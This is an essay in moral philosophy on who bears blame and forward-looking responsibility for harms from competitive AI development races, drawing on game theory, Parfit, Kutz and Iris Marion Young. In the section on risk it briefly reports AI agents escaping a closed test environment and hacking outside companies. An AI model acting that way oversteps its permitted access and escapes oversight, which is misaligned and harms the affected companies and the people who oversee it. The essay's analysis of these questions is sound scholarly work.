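# Structural responsibility for harms produced by competitive technology races

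## What a technology race is and what responsibility can mean

A technology race is a competition to develop a technology first, in which going faster raises the risk of harm and a participant that holds back alone loses its position. The nuclear build-up of the Cold War is the usual historical example. In 2026 the term mostly refers to artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies are competing to train the most capable models, and many officials in Washington see a parallel contest between the United States and China. A participant is any agent whose conduct helps keep the race going, including companies, governments, investors, suppliers and individual employees.

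Technology races make it hard to say who is responsible for the harm they cause. If a developer skips a round of safety tests because a rival is about to release, it can say that competition left it no choice. The rival can say the same, and both may be telling the truth. The philosopher Iris Marion Young used the word "structure" for roughly this kind of situation, in which many people acting within accepted rules together produce a harm that none of them intends. Whether the race is a good excuse, and what a participant commits to by offering it, depends on what we mean by "race" and "responsibility."

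### Three features of a race

Many competitions pose little danger, such as one between two firms trying to bring out a lighter bicycle. Dangerous competitions combine a large reward for being first, a trade-off between speed and safety, and a disadvantage for anyone who holds back alone.

Some people think the reward for winning an AI race would be enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Against racing to AGI*. They use AGI to mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing think that whoever builds it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to take control over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this, because a rival only slightly behind might be able to resist, steal the leading model or sabotage the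 data centre. But participants act on the reward they believe in, so a mistaken belief can keep a race going.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that safety work reduces capability because checks and staged releases slow a project down. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise assumes that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. This trade-off is only a tendency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always make products less safe, since liability and the commercial value of reliable systems push developers towards safety. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that developers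 will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, for fear of a public and regulatory backlash.

The third feature is pressure against unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or holding back without assurance that rivals will do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This pressure makes an excuse possible, because a developer that could slow down without putting itself at a disadvantage could not cite competition as its reason for continuing.

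In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that AI development is a race, pointing to low government investment, researchers who still moved freely between laboratories and countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. But they used a narrower definition, on which an actor races only if it makes its decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before others. The three features require no such motive, so a company can be in a race even if its managers think only about next quarter's customers.

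### Two payoff tables

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of a race. In both, two developers, A and B, can each be careful or race. Each number is a developer's own rating of how good an outcome is for it.

The first picture is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 3, B 3 | A −3, B 4 |
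| **A races** | A 4, B −3 | A 1, B 1 |

Suppose B is careful. Then A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. Suppose B races. Then A gets −3 by being careful and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same reasoning holds for B, so both race and end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The general condition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), is that defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. (The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.)

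The second picture is an assurance game. One number changes for each developer, the payoff for racing alone, which falls from 4 to 2:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 3, B 3 | A −3, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B −3 | A 1, B 1 |

A developer that races alone might do worse than if both developers were careful, because it is exposed to the danger of what it has built. In that case, A prefers to be careful if B is careful, but still prefers to race if B races. Both being careful and both racing are stable outcomes once reached, and both developers prefer the careful one.

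Mutual care can still be hard to reach. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.8. So a developer that is 70 per cent confident that its rival will be careful still does better by racing, even though it would much rather that both held back. The threshold is this high mainly because of the penalty for being left behind. If the lone careful developer got 0 instead of −3, a confidence of just over 50 per cent would be enough.

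What a developer ought to do may depend on which table describes the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still gain by racing. Self-interested developers will stop only if somebody changes the payoffs, for example with a penalty. In the assurance game, they need good evidence about each other, so the priority is inspection or some other way for developers to show that they are holding back. A developer that raced can truthfully say "I would have lost by holding back, whatever they did" in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the assurance game. Its decision to race in the assurance game relies on a belief about what its rival will do, and one can fairly ask how hard it tried to find out.

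Which table fits AI is in dispute. The news site Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is an assurance game (they say "trust dilemma"), because war, loss of control or the collapse of democratic checks would spoil the victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma, lower the value of racing because it is dangerous and the prize is doubtful, and conclude that racing no longer dominates. But in their table, racing alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, that would be a weak prisoner's dilemma, because racing never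 does worse than restraint and sometimes does better. To be an assurance game, winning alone must be worth less than mutual restraint, and Katzke and Futerman's list of dangers is meant to show why it would be.

For Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends on how bad states believe a loss of control would be. If they think it would do little harm, racing is the only stable outcome. Past a certain threshold, they are in a world of trust, where a mutual pause is also stable. Both tables may be wrong, however. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn more in each round than two safe ones, unlike in either table. The race as a whole becomes a dilemma only when the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13 per cent, calculated from the game's published totals (59 for a safe pair and 68,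 before risk, for an unsafe one).

Both tables leave out everyone except the two developers. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge making the same simplification. In their model, a disaster matters only because it ends the two firms' profits, and they note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took wider losses into account. Considering other people can reverse the conclusion about whether to build. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. The government considers Chinese dominance no better than loss of control, so it builds. Someone in Brazil has no obvious reason to consider the two equally bad. If a Chinese system would also carry a 10 per cent chance of loss of control, American restraint cuts that person's risk from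 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for a race often mean different things by the word. In one sense, being responsible for something just means causing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a faulty gasket, which can be responsible for a car's breakdown even though nobody blames it.

Being blameworthy takes more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response to a person whom one judges morally responsible for something wrong or bad. A good excuse can defeat blame. Aristotle's list of excuses included coercion and the force of circumstances, and a participant in a race who pleads competitive pressure is appealing to something like these. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who had no real choice at the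 time may still deserve blame for getting into that position. A company founded to compete at the frontier, for example, had at least the initial choice of whether to enter the race.

A person can owe compensation without being to blame. A driver who swerves into a parked car to avoid a child has done nothing blameworthy, but most people would expect the driver or an insurer to pay for the damage. A person can also have a duty to act without having caused the problem. Someone who walks past a burning house, for example, ought to call the fire brigade.

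Philosophers group causing a harm, being blameworthy for it and owing compensation for it as backward-looking responsibility, because all three concern something already done. The duty to act is forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what somebody must bring about or prevent from now on. Evidence that settles a question about one kind can leave the other open. For example, proof that a developer acted under severe pressure helps determine how much blame it deserves for last year's release, but is little help in deciding what it should do next year.

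### Responsibility for a risk

Some harm has already occurred. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. But the harms that dominate the debate, such as losing control of a system much more capable than people, have not happened and may never, so nobody can yet have caused them. The participants may still have imposed a risk of them on a very large number of people who did not agree to it.

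Most people think it can be wrong to expose someone to a danger even if no harm results. In *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), Smith discusses a case in which A exposes B to a danger and B escapes unhurt. Smith observes that it would still have been permissible to stop A by force and, unless A had a strong reason or excuse, legitimate to punish A afterwards. That exception matters for a technology race because participants will say that the competition gives them such a reason or excuse.

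Philosophers disagree about why imposing a risk is wrong. A popular answer is that being at risk is itself a harm. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) calls this the Harm View, and the legal philosopher Stephen Perry rejects it. If risk is a harm, people now at risk may already have a claim to compensation. If Perry is right, a developer that exposes millions of people to a danger that then passes has not harmed them merely by exposing them to it, though it may have wronged them, and others may have been entitled to stop it.

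Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that nobody can have a right against every risk, because ordinary life would become impossible, but that a serious ethics of rights cannot permit every risk either and must find the proper limits. Those limits depend partly on what people can know and control. van de Poel and Sand note that people may be unable to know a technological risk before it occurs, and that many philosophers think nobody can be responsible for what lies beyond their control. Ignorance is a weak excuse for the biggest AI risks, because Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns of a "real risk" that development will outrun human control. Their remaining excuse is lack of control, since they say that no single company can slow the race.

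### The two claims

There are therefore two claims to test. The first is that being in a race reduces each participant's blame for the harm or risk it helps to produce. The second is that the race gives each participant a duty to change the terms of the competition, for instance by pressing for common rules or accepting inspection. These claims are independent, and there are arguments for accepting both, either one alone, or neither, though public argument tends to treat the first as implying the second.

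Both claims could be true of the same developer. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a developer that is careful while its rival races gives up 4 points, which may excuse some of its racing. It can also lobby for a 2-point penalty on anyone who races alone, which would turn the first table into the second. Perhaps only the claim about blame holds for a junior engineer, who works under the pressure but cannot change it, if nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. A company that joined by choice, boasted of its speed and fought every proposed rule could bear full blame and also have a duty to repair what it helped to build.

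A person can also reject both claims. Someone who thinks it plainly wrong to risk strangers' lives may hold that pressure excuses nothing and that a participant's duty is to stop, whether or not the race changes. Someone who believes that winning the race protects the free world may also reject both, because they see no blame to reduce and no reason to change the race.

This independence becomes more complicated over time. If a participant had a duty to change the race and could have done something about it but did nothing, it must also answer for that failure. The pressure of the race excuses this inaction less than it excused the racing.

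## The argument that shared causation dilutes each participant's blame

A participant in a race can also argue that it deserves less blame because many others contributed to the harm. If several companies raced to build a dangerous kind of AI and it did enormous damage, each company could say it was only one cause among many, and so could its investors, suppliers and engineers. If each of them did deserve less blame for that reason, there might be nobody who deserved much blame for a very large harm.

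The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Two usual responses are to hold whoever is at the top responsible or to hold the whole group responsible. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

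Anyone who argues that shared causation dilutes blame has to explain why each participant is less to blame when more people are involved. They might say that nobody had enough knowledge or control, that each contributed only a small part, that someone else would have done the same thing, or that each acted reasonably given what the others were doing. People tend to conflate these arguments, but one can apply to a participant even if the others don't.

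### Officials in one organisation and rival firms

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, concedes that after a disaster the individual mistakes often look small beside the damage, even when added together. He therefore recommends appointing independent and knowledgeable overseers to find and correct faults in how the organisation works. If they neglect the job, we will know whom to blame next time. His proposal relies on the fact that officials in a ministry share an employer, and that somebody above them has the authority to reorganise their work.

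Thompson's case of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill is closer to a race because it involved several firms. A drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, many of which saved the companies time and money. But these firms were working together on one well. The credit rating agencies before the financial crisis are a better comparison, since they competed for the same customers. Investment banks pressed them for high ratings, and rating complex securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Thompson doesn't accept that the agencies had no choice, because they could have lowered the ratings earlier. They eventually lowered them anyway, and the delay made the consequences worse for everyone.

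Rival AI developers have no common superior except a government, and those in rival states have none. They also hide much of their work from each other. A single developer might cause the whole harm by losing control of a powerful enough system, whereas an official's signature usually has no effect until other officials act on it.

Work is also divided among many people inside each laboratory. One engineer writes training code, another builds the tests, and a manager approves the release. If something goes wrong, the engineer can blame the manager, and the manager can blame the rival laboratory. An excuse that works for an individual may fail for the laboratory, and vice versa. For example, an engineer may not know that a colleague's test failed, but the laboratory can't plead the same ignorance, because it could have combined what the two employees knew.

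### Not enough knowledge or control

Modern AI systems make ignorance a more plausible excuse than it would be for a bridge builder. *Mele's Digital Zygote* discusses the view that developers are negligent if they fail to guard against a neural network's foreseeable bad decisions, and notes that these decisions seem hard to foresee. One could conclude that there is sometimes nobody to blame. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, draws the opposite conclusion, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. (Whether a joint harm can leave a true responsibility void, with no individual responsible for it, depends partly on how one defines responsibility.)

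Under Thompson's standard, an executive is negligent if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if no one foresaw the particular failure. Thompson cites strong incentives to finish quickly as a reason to expect compromises on safety, and a race creates those incentives. An executive who says "we had to hurry because of our rivals" has therefore admitted to knowing one of the main warning signs.

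Junior staff have a better claim to ignorance, though not always a good one. In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue that AI developers (individual engineers and data scientists) are central to the business but marginal in discussions of its ethics, and that this is morally unjustifiable. They draw on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's work on "adversary roles", such as a trial lawyer's, in which people claim that the role permits what would otherwise be wrong. They then compare existing studies of engineers with Thompson's work on excuses. According to a summary in Devdiscourse, *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame* (2025), there were 12 such studies and four recurring excuses: engineers said that they had not intended the misuse of their systems, could not have predicted it, were following company orders, or were working on something inevitable.

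In the same summary, the reply to engineers who plead company orders is that they often have discretion over things like model parameters and performance thresholds. Griffin and her co-authors also found that engineers see themselves as responsible for more than their job description, but lack colleagues to discuss ethical choices with and workplaces that make it easy to act on them. In Maastricht University's interview *AI's moral architects*, Griffin said that an engineer who objects to a task can quit, do the work badly on purpose, claim that it isn't technically feasible, or become a whistleblower and probably give up their career. She would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives but still expect engineers to account for their choices.

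This research covers AI work in general, and interviews show what people say about their choices more reliably than what they could have done. Still, it suggests that many engineers have some control but would face serious personal consequences for using it. Those consequences are a reason to blame engineers less for staying silent, but they do little to excuse the employer that imposes them.

### Only a small part

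Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) gives the best-known reply to the idea that small contributions don't count. A hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate of 100, because nobody can detect the loss of a single bean. As quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", but together they have eaten 10,000 beans, and every villager goes hungry.

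Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's contribution as a fraction of the harm rather than zero. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) calls this his Principle of Divisibility. Since each bandit has eaten 100 beans, each is responsible for one lunch, as in the week before.

The dilution argument treats the harm as something to divide among participants, which can give strange answers. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described five "mistakes in moral mathematics". They are crediting each person with an equal share of what a group does, considering only the effects of single acts and not those of sets of acts, and ignoring any of three things when they involve enough people: very small chances, very small effects and imperceptible effects.

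Parfit argues against equal shares with a case in which four rescuers can save 100 trapped miners. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go elsewhere, someone else will take your place with the miners. If you join, your equal share is 25 lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners would be saved without you, so you should go elsewhere.

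Dividing responsibility into shares also works poorly for harm. Suppose that two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, and it seems odd to hold each responsible for half a death. Parfit argues that each acts wrongly because they kill the man together. If a third gunman had joined in, the first two would be no less guilty.

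Parfit applies this to effects too small to notice in his case of the harmless torturers. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks that each torturer acts just as wrongly as in the old days.

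Parfit gives two possible explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may add a real but unnoticeable amount to the pain of a thousand people, which adds up to a lot of pain. Or each may act wrongly by belonging to a group that together causes severe pain. Parfit believes that unnoticeable harms exist, but he prefers to rely on the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

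Some philosophers accept Parfit's verdict but dispute his reasoning. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people but finds his three main arguments "highly questionable". *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses two critics of Parfit's appeal to sets of acts. Frank Jackson denies that people who judge acts by their consequences need this appeal. Ben Eggleston thinks it commits Parfit to saying that mere participation can matter morally, which fits badly with Parfit's reasons for rejecting equal shares.

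If small contributions carried only small responsibility, there would also be strict limits on what anyone could permissibly do to stop them. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers a person who will inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many people unless stopped. He suggests that in some cases it may be permissible to kill that person in the victims' defence.

Blame has no fixed total to divide among participants, so one participant's blame need not shrink as more people share it. The dilution argument may sound plausible because compensation does have a fixed total. A victim with a million dollars of damage has a claim to a million dollars, so if one defendant pays more, the others can pay less.

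### Helping and taking part

An individual might accept all this and still ask why they should hold back if it will make no difference. Kagan (2011) describes the difficult cases as ones in which enough people acting together produce a bad result, but no individual's act seems to matter whatever the others do. One reply is that if some act must eventually trigger the bad result, each act has a small chance of being that one, and a small chance of causing a very large harm can be a strong reason to hold back.

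Julia Nefsky doubts that this argument works in every case. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that a person can help bring about an outcome that would have happened without them, as long as their contribution isn't superfluous. On her account, it isn't superfluous if, when they act, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act that way. In Parfit's example of a superfluous contribution, a cart carrying water to thirsty men is already full, so an extra pint would only run down the drain. Before the cart is full, a pint can help even if no drinker will notice it.

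Similarly, a developer that keeps its safety tests while others drop theirs may not change how the race ends. But if the race could still go badly because too few developers are careful, its care can help. This is a reason to be careful from now on, and only indirectly a reason to blame someone who wasn't.

Under Christopher Kutz's complicity principle, set out in *Complicity* (2000), people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally participate in it, however little difference each one makes. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, where thousands of airmen took part and the raid would have gone much the same without any one of them. The intention required is fairly modest, since a person only has to intend to do their part in something the group does together.

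It isn't obvious that rivals intend to take part in a common project. Wanting each other to fail doesn't rule it out, because two boxers want each other to fail and still intend to have a fight together. But each boxer needs an opponent, whereas a company racing to build the best AI model would be happy for its competitors to drop out. It responds to them without joining them in a common project. So I think the principle doesn't apply between rivals for most of what they do, though it would if they worked together to defeat a safety law.

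Kutz's view applies easily inside a laboratory. Engineers on the same model intend to build it together, so each is accountable for what they build, even if the model would have been much the same without that engineer. The view is harder to apply to customers. Katz, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, doubts that buying something amounts to joining a group action, but argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong without making any difference to it. Rivals could contribute in the same way, because each helps to create the pressure on the others, whatever it intends.

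### Someone else would have done it

Replaceability is the claim that if one participant withdrew, another would do the same thing and the outcome would not change. Thompson calls the plea based on this claim the "excuse from alternative cause". He objects that it clears everyone. If A escapes responsibility because B would have done it, B can escape because C would have, and so on until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By this test, a contract killer is still a murderer even if another killer would have taken the job.

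Replaceability can still matter to someone deciding what to do next. Suppose that five developers each carry an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid one is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one withdraws and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. But other things may change:

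| What follows the withdrawal | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the developer's place | 7.8% |
| A newcomer with a 1% risk takes its place | 8.7% |
| A newcomer with a 2% risk takes its place | 9.6% |
| A newcomer with a 3% risk takes its place | 10.5% |
| The other four expand, and each one's risk rises to 2.5% | 9.6% |

A developer that withdraws from the race achieves nothing if an equally risky developer replaces it, and makes things worse if the replacement is more careless. A careful developer could therefore have a good reason to stay, but only if it really is more careful than whoever would replace it, and developers can easily believe this about themselves.

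A participant who withdraws is rarely certain to be replaced. If there is a 90 per cent chance of an equally risky newcomer and a 10 per cent chance of none, withdrawal lowers the total risk by about 0.18 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that reduction saves nearly 15 million lives in expectation. Parfit makes the same point about nuclear engineers. If they ignored one-in-a-million chances of failure, there would fairly soon be a disaster, given enough components and enough days.

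Replacement also takes time. If the 2 per cent is a yearly risk and the newcomer needs a year to get started, the total risk is 7.8 per cent in the first year and 9.6 per cent in each later year. Over five years, the chance of a catastrophe falls from about 39.7 to 38.4 per cent. If the danger instead comes from a single step, such as switching on a particular kind of system, the delay only postpones it unless somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. If a year of safety research cut the newcomer's risk to 1.5 per cent, the total would fall from 9.6 to about 9.1 per cent.

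The assumption of independence also matters, because developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where either all five cause a catastrophe or none does, the total risk is 2 per cent, and it stays the same if one developer withdraws, even if nobody takes its place. The five are then like the two gunmen, and Parfit's appeal to what they do together is a better guide than the difference each one makes.

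So replaceability is a weak excuse for what a participant has already done, but it can be a good reason to think that leaving would achieve little. The reason is stronger for an engineer whom the company could replace in a month than for one of a handful of frontier developers, whose staff, chips and money would take time to reassemble elsewhere. A company that tells investors that nobody else can do what it does will also struggle to tell its critics that somebody else would. (Experimenters have studied whether the excuse makes people behave worse, which is a separate question from whether it is a good one.)

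### Each acted reasonably given the others

A participant might drop all these claims and say only that it made the best of a bad situation. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether it did even that. She points out that many people going fast doesn't mean that going fast is each one's best move. She compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city has little reason to join in just because others are doing it. Grace also objects that people use the supposed race to justify serious harm to others, and to give up on coordination because they assume their rivals can't be influenced.

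If racing is the best move for a developer, that shows only that racing serves the developer's own interests. Thompson compares officials who say "I had no choice" to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. But the captain sacrifices goods to save lives, while a developer that cuts its testing to keep its market share is closer to risking lives to protect its business.

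Thompson advises asking which alternatives were realistically available. Regulators in the Gulf may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety to match the risk. Likewise, a developer that could not realistically stop might have been able to keep its tests, report its failures or support common rules. If so, competition does not excuse its failure to do those things.

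Parfit's treatment of the torturers also raises a difficulty for this defence. On his principle, an act that adds to a group's harm is wrong partly because the person knows that enough others will act in the same way, yet the racer cites this knowledge as an excuse. The excuse can be reconciled with Parfit's principle if the racer's participation reduces the total harm, as it would if a more careless firm were waiting to take its place. But the racer would then be claiming to have done some good and should be able to explain how.

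Of the four arguments, this one gives the best reason to reduce a company's blame, though only for some companies. A smaller developer that tried to find out whether its rivals would hold back, learned that they wouldn't, and took every precaution it could deserves less blame for carrying on. Engineers who had little information and would have lost their careers by objecting can also fairly plead limited knowledge and control. The defence is much weaker for a company that sets the pace, because the others are reacting in large part to its speed.

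## Iris Marion Young's account of responsibility for structures, applied to a race

If enough participants have a good excuse, a race could do great harm and leave few people to blame for it. Young thought that people who are not to blame for a harm can still have a responsibility to act. She developed the idea in lectures and articles before her death in 2006, and her book *Responsibility for Justice* appeared in 2011. Her main examples were the housing and clothing industries, which share features with a technology race.

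### What a structure is

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) describes a social structure as a combination of institutional rules, everyday routines, resources and physical things such as roads. People have to take most of it as given when they act, and it changes slowly. The structure also puts people in different positions. For example, someone looking for a flat has fewer options than someone who owns a block of flats, although the owner faces constraints too.

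Young holds that a structure exists only in what people do, and she warns against picturing it as an object apart from them. People act on what they know about how others behave, and this sustains the structure. For example, families move to the suburbs because they expect better schools there, and their arrival helps improve the schools. Expectations about rivals can work the same way. A developer buys more chips because it expects its competitors to buy more, and its purchase gives them a reason to expect the same of it.

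Past decisions also leave physical traces. A railway line can influence a city's housing market long after the planners have retired, and a company with an expensive data centre has a reason to keep training larger models in it. Sometimes the combined result of people's actions defeats their aims, an outcome Jean-Paul Sartre called a "counter-finality". An example would be a company that entered the AI race to make it safer but mainly increased the competitive pressure on the others.

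### Sandy's search for a flat

Young's best-known case is a fictional single mother called Sandy. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums, so she has to leave. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere closer. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on the down payment for a car and, after two months, settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is normal in that market. She can't pay it, and she and her two children may become homeless.

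Nobody in the story has cheated Sandy or discriminated against her. The first landlord didn't have to sell, but Young argues that neither the law nor ordinary morality expects a landlord to find his tenants new homes before selling a building. Many other people contributed to the shortage, including professionals who wanted to live in the city centre and officials who decided where houses could go. Most had little idea they were doing so.

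Young still calls Sandy's situation an injustice. Sandy has a steady job and has done nothing to deserve her situation. Anyone who understood the housing market could have predicted that some people would end up where she is, so it isn't bad luck like being struck by lightning. It results from human arrangements, which people could change.

### The liability model and the factory owner's excuse

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, a particular agent, which may be a company, is held responsible for harm it caused voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. An agent that had no choice, or whose ignorance was excusable, is less to blame or not to blame at all. Young also includes strict liability in the model, where someone must pay for damage they did not intend and could not control.

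Young wanted to supplement this model, not replace it. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), she wrote about sweatshops, where workers as young as 13 sew clothes for 10 to 16 hours a day. She thought that managers who broke labour laws should be punished, and that governments that let them do so deserved blame.

But the factory owners have an excuse that AI developers would recognise. They say they are already close to insolvency and can't afford better ventilation or time off for workers because competitors would undercut them. Young thinks this excuse is often plausible. The usual remedy is a legal minimum standard for every factory, so that decent employers need not fear being undersold by less scrupulous ones.

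Governments can make the same excuse. Poor countries compete for investment, and some exempt whole zones from tax and regulation to attract it. Young accepts that some of these governments are under severe constraints, but she sees no excuse for American governments that fail to enforce labour standards. Companies therefore compete within a larger competition between states, as they do in AI. How far the pressure excuses a company or government depends on how much it could do about it.

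### The five features in an AI race

Young's alternative to the liability model is the social connection model, which holds that everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2006), the full version of her article, lists five features that distinguish the two models.

In Young's model, finding one party guilty does not clear the others who contributed to a harm, whereas convicting one suspect in a criminal case usually does. If a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers, the brands that sell the clothes and the customers who buy them still share responsibility. Suppose an AI developer skips some tests and its model causes a disaster. The developer may be liable, but its investors, suppliers and rivals also helped create the pressure to skip the tests. If we blamed only the developer, a rival that skipped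 the same tests but happened to avoid a disaster would look innocent.

Young also argues for judging background conditions. Blame usually picks out a departure from what is normal, and so assumes that normal conduct is acceptable. In a race, normal conduct may be the problem. If every developer tests a new model for two weeks when it needs two months, none falls below the industry's standard. This may be the feature of her account that best fits AI, because the industry is new and its customs formed during the race.

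Young's focus more on the future than on the past also suits a race. Unlike a robbery, which is over by the time anyone asks who did it, sweatshops keep harming people until somebody changes how the industry works. Young thinks closing one achieves little because two more are likely to open elsewhere. The AI race is also still going on, and a loss of control might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Young still studies the past, because people have to know how a structure arose in order to change it, but she does not do so to find the perpetrators.

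Young also describes this responsibility as shared, an idea she takes from the philosopher Larry May. May distinguishes shared responsibility from collective responsibility, in which a body such as a corporation can be responsible for something even if none of its members is. Shared responsibility belongs to each person, but only in part, and nobody can say exactly which part of the outcome is theirs. For example, if five AI developers each release models faster because the others do, there may be no definite number of months by which each has sped up AI development.

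Victims share the responsibility too. Young thinks that garment workers ought to organise against sweatshops, with help from others, because they have the most to gain and know the factories from inside. Engineers at AI companies are in a partly similar position, because they know what happens in the laboratory and would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did roughly what Young recommends, although they are much better paid than garment workers and far safer when they speak out.

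Young argues that people can discharge this responsibility only through collective action. A shopper who boycotts sweatshop clothing on her own will not change anyone's working conditions. She has to persuade others and press with them for new rules, which is why Young calls the responsibility political, in a sense close to Hannah Arendt's. Developers similarly say that one company can't slow the race by slowing down. If that is true, the company should try to bring about an agreement that would slow it.

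In her 2003 lecture, Young instead listed the feature that people have discretion over how to carry out their responsibility. A developer might press for a law, publish its safety research or invite inspectors in. But Young follows the philosopher Robert Goodin in distinguishing a duty, which requires a particular act, from a responsibility, which requires an outcome. A developer that only signs an open letter has therefore not done enough if it could feasibly have achieved more.

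Young's claim that this responsibility can be met only by acting with others is harder to accept for a frontier developer than for a shopper. A developer that withdraws can noticeably lower the total risk if nobody takes its place, whereas no shopper has that much influence over sweatshops. A developer may therefore be able to do something worthwhile alone, even if it also has to work with others. Calling for common rules also doesn't excuse a developer for skipping tests, because Young keeps the liability model alongside her own.

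### Developers compared with brands and shoppers

Young had two main reasons for not blaming people for Sandy's situation. Nobody can trace any part of the housing shortage to a particular person's choices, and many of those who contribute to it don't know it. Both reasons are much weaker for frontier developers. There are few enough of them that an investigator with access to their records could reconstruct who released what, when, and in response to whom, and several of their leaders have publicly described the danger. Young's reasons still apply to someone who uses a chatbot to write emails.

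However, the clothing industry has powerful companies too. Young reports that the retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and that Disney licensed products in more than 30,000 factories. The big brands usually make large profits, while the small factories at the end of the chain are barely solvent. A frontier developer makes the same excuse as the factory owner, but its resources are closer to those of a brand. It also does the dangerous work itself, whereas a brand can say that someone else runs the factory.

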